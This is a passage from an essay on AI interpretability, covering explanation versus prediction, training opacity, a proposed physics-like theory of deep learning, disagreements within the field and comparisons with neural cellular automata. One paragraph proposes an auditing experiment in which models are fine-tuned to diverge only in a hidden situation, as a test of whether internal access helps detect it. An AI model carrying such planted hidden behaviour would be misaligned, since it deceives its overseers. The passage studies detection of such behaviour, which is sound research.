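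Explaining mechanisms is also useful for reasons that have little to do with rare failures. An accurate prediction is not enough in two cases that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes in an April 2025 essay arguing for more work on interpretability. The first is decisions that the law requires someone to be able to explain. The second is biology, where he says models can find patterns in DNA and protein data that people struggle to understand, so better predictions bring no biological insight.

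Researchers can have access to a mechanism without understanding it. Stein and Raidl (2026) make this point about training in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Researchers know the rule that updates a network's weights and can record every step, but often cannot explain why training goes as it does. Stein and Raidl attribute this to feedback between successive updates and to sensitivity to the starting weights and training data. They think some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. Their argument is about training, so a finished network could still contain a circuit that is easy to understand, even if nobody can explain how training produced it.

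### A theory that joins the levels

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that different levels of explanation depend on each other. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, and their own project, which they call learning mechanics, to physics. Learning mechanics aims to find mathematical laws of training, such as how a model's error falls as the model and its dataset grow.

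They expect this theory to help interpretability in two ways. It could show when common assumptions hold, for instance that a model represents each feature as a direction in its activity, or that only a small part of the network matters for a given input. It could also explain why particular circuits form during training. Interpretability also provides specific discoveries, such as induction heads, for the theory to explain.

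Learning mechanics is in one sense the least detailed of the three, although the comparison with physics could suggest it is the most detailed. It mostly describes aggregate quantities, such as the average error over a dataset, rather than individual weights. Simon and colleagues place it furthest from psychology because these quantities reveal little about what a model's features mean. The coarseness of a description therefore does not determine how close it is to outward behaviour. A loss curve averages over a whole network without describing any particular answer, and an induction head, though only one small component, may help explain an important ability.

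Learning mechanics would not settle the question of assurance either. Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of average cases over guarantees about the worst case. A law could predict a model's error rate almost perfectly without identifying the inputs that cause the errors. Simon and colleagues do hope the theory will eventually provide rigorous foundations for safety work, partly by supporting interpretability.

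### Where the disagreement lies

The "top-down" and "bottom-up" approaches overlap. Representation engineering, which is top-down, uses internal activity, and bottom-up research on induction heads began with observed behaviour. Interpretability researchers also disagree about how complete an explanation should be. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic one that mostly wants to intervene in particular cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* divides the field into six orientations, which make different trade-offs between completeness, the resources required and the range of models their methods apply to. One focuses on how structures form during training, and another on automating interpretability. The pragmatic camp and the supporters of representation engineering both want useful control, which doesn't require a complete account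 of the mechanism.

The deeper disagreement is whether large models have mechanisms that are simple enough for people to understand and also account for rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that this is an assumption, and take years of disappointing results as a sign that it is wrong. A supporter of the ambitious approach can reply that the field is young and that testing outputs will never cover every input. Both points may be true. But if no such mechanisms exist, the gaps in behavioural tests do not make mechanistic tests any better, and we may have to accept limited assurance from both.

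An experiment could narrow this disagreement. One group of researchers would fine-tune two copies of a language model to respond alike in ordinary use but differently in one unusual situation. Two other groups, not told what the situation is, would get equal time and computing power to find the difference. One could only test outputs, while the other could also examine the internals. Repeating this with many pairs and many kinds of difference would show when internal access helps and how much, but not whether the same methods find differences that nobody planted.

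### From small automata to language models

People can control a global property of a neural cellular automaton without knowing the mechanism behind it, and normal runs may not reveal how the system responds to damage or to a few altered parts. These automata are therefore counterexamples to any claim that such things are impossible in learned systems, but we can't infer from them how common such cases are in language models.

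The reasons for simple global behaviour may also differ. The gecko returns to nearly the same picture from many starting states, but a language model has no single text to return to. Each new word becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can change the rest of the answer. Holtzman and colleagues mention one exception, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. This repetition looks much more like an attractor, but it is a failure and doesn't explain how the model produces useful answers.

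The local mechanisms also differ. An NCA updates every cell with one shared rule, based on nearby cells, whereas each layer of a transformer has its own weights, and a word can directly affect the processing of another word thousands of places later. A language model might therefore have specialised components that an NCA could not, and some of them might be easier to interpret than the gecko's hidden channels.

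Larger models could be harder or easier to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that mechanistic findings from small models will extend to the largest ones. Simon and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that networks represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, although recent work finds that this depends on how one measures similarity. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small or handcrafted systems, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of large ones. If they are right, large models may vary less from one training run to the next than the three geckos with differently shaped attractors did.
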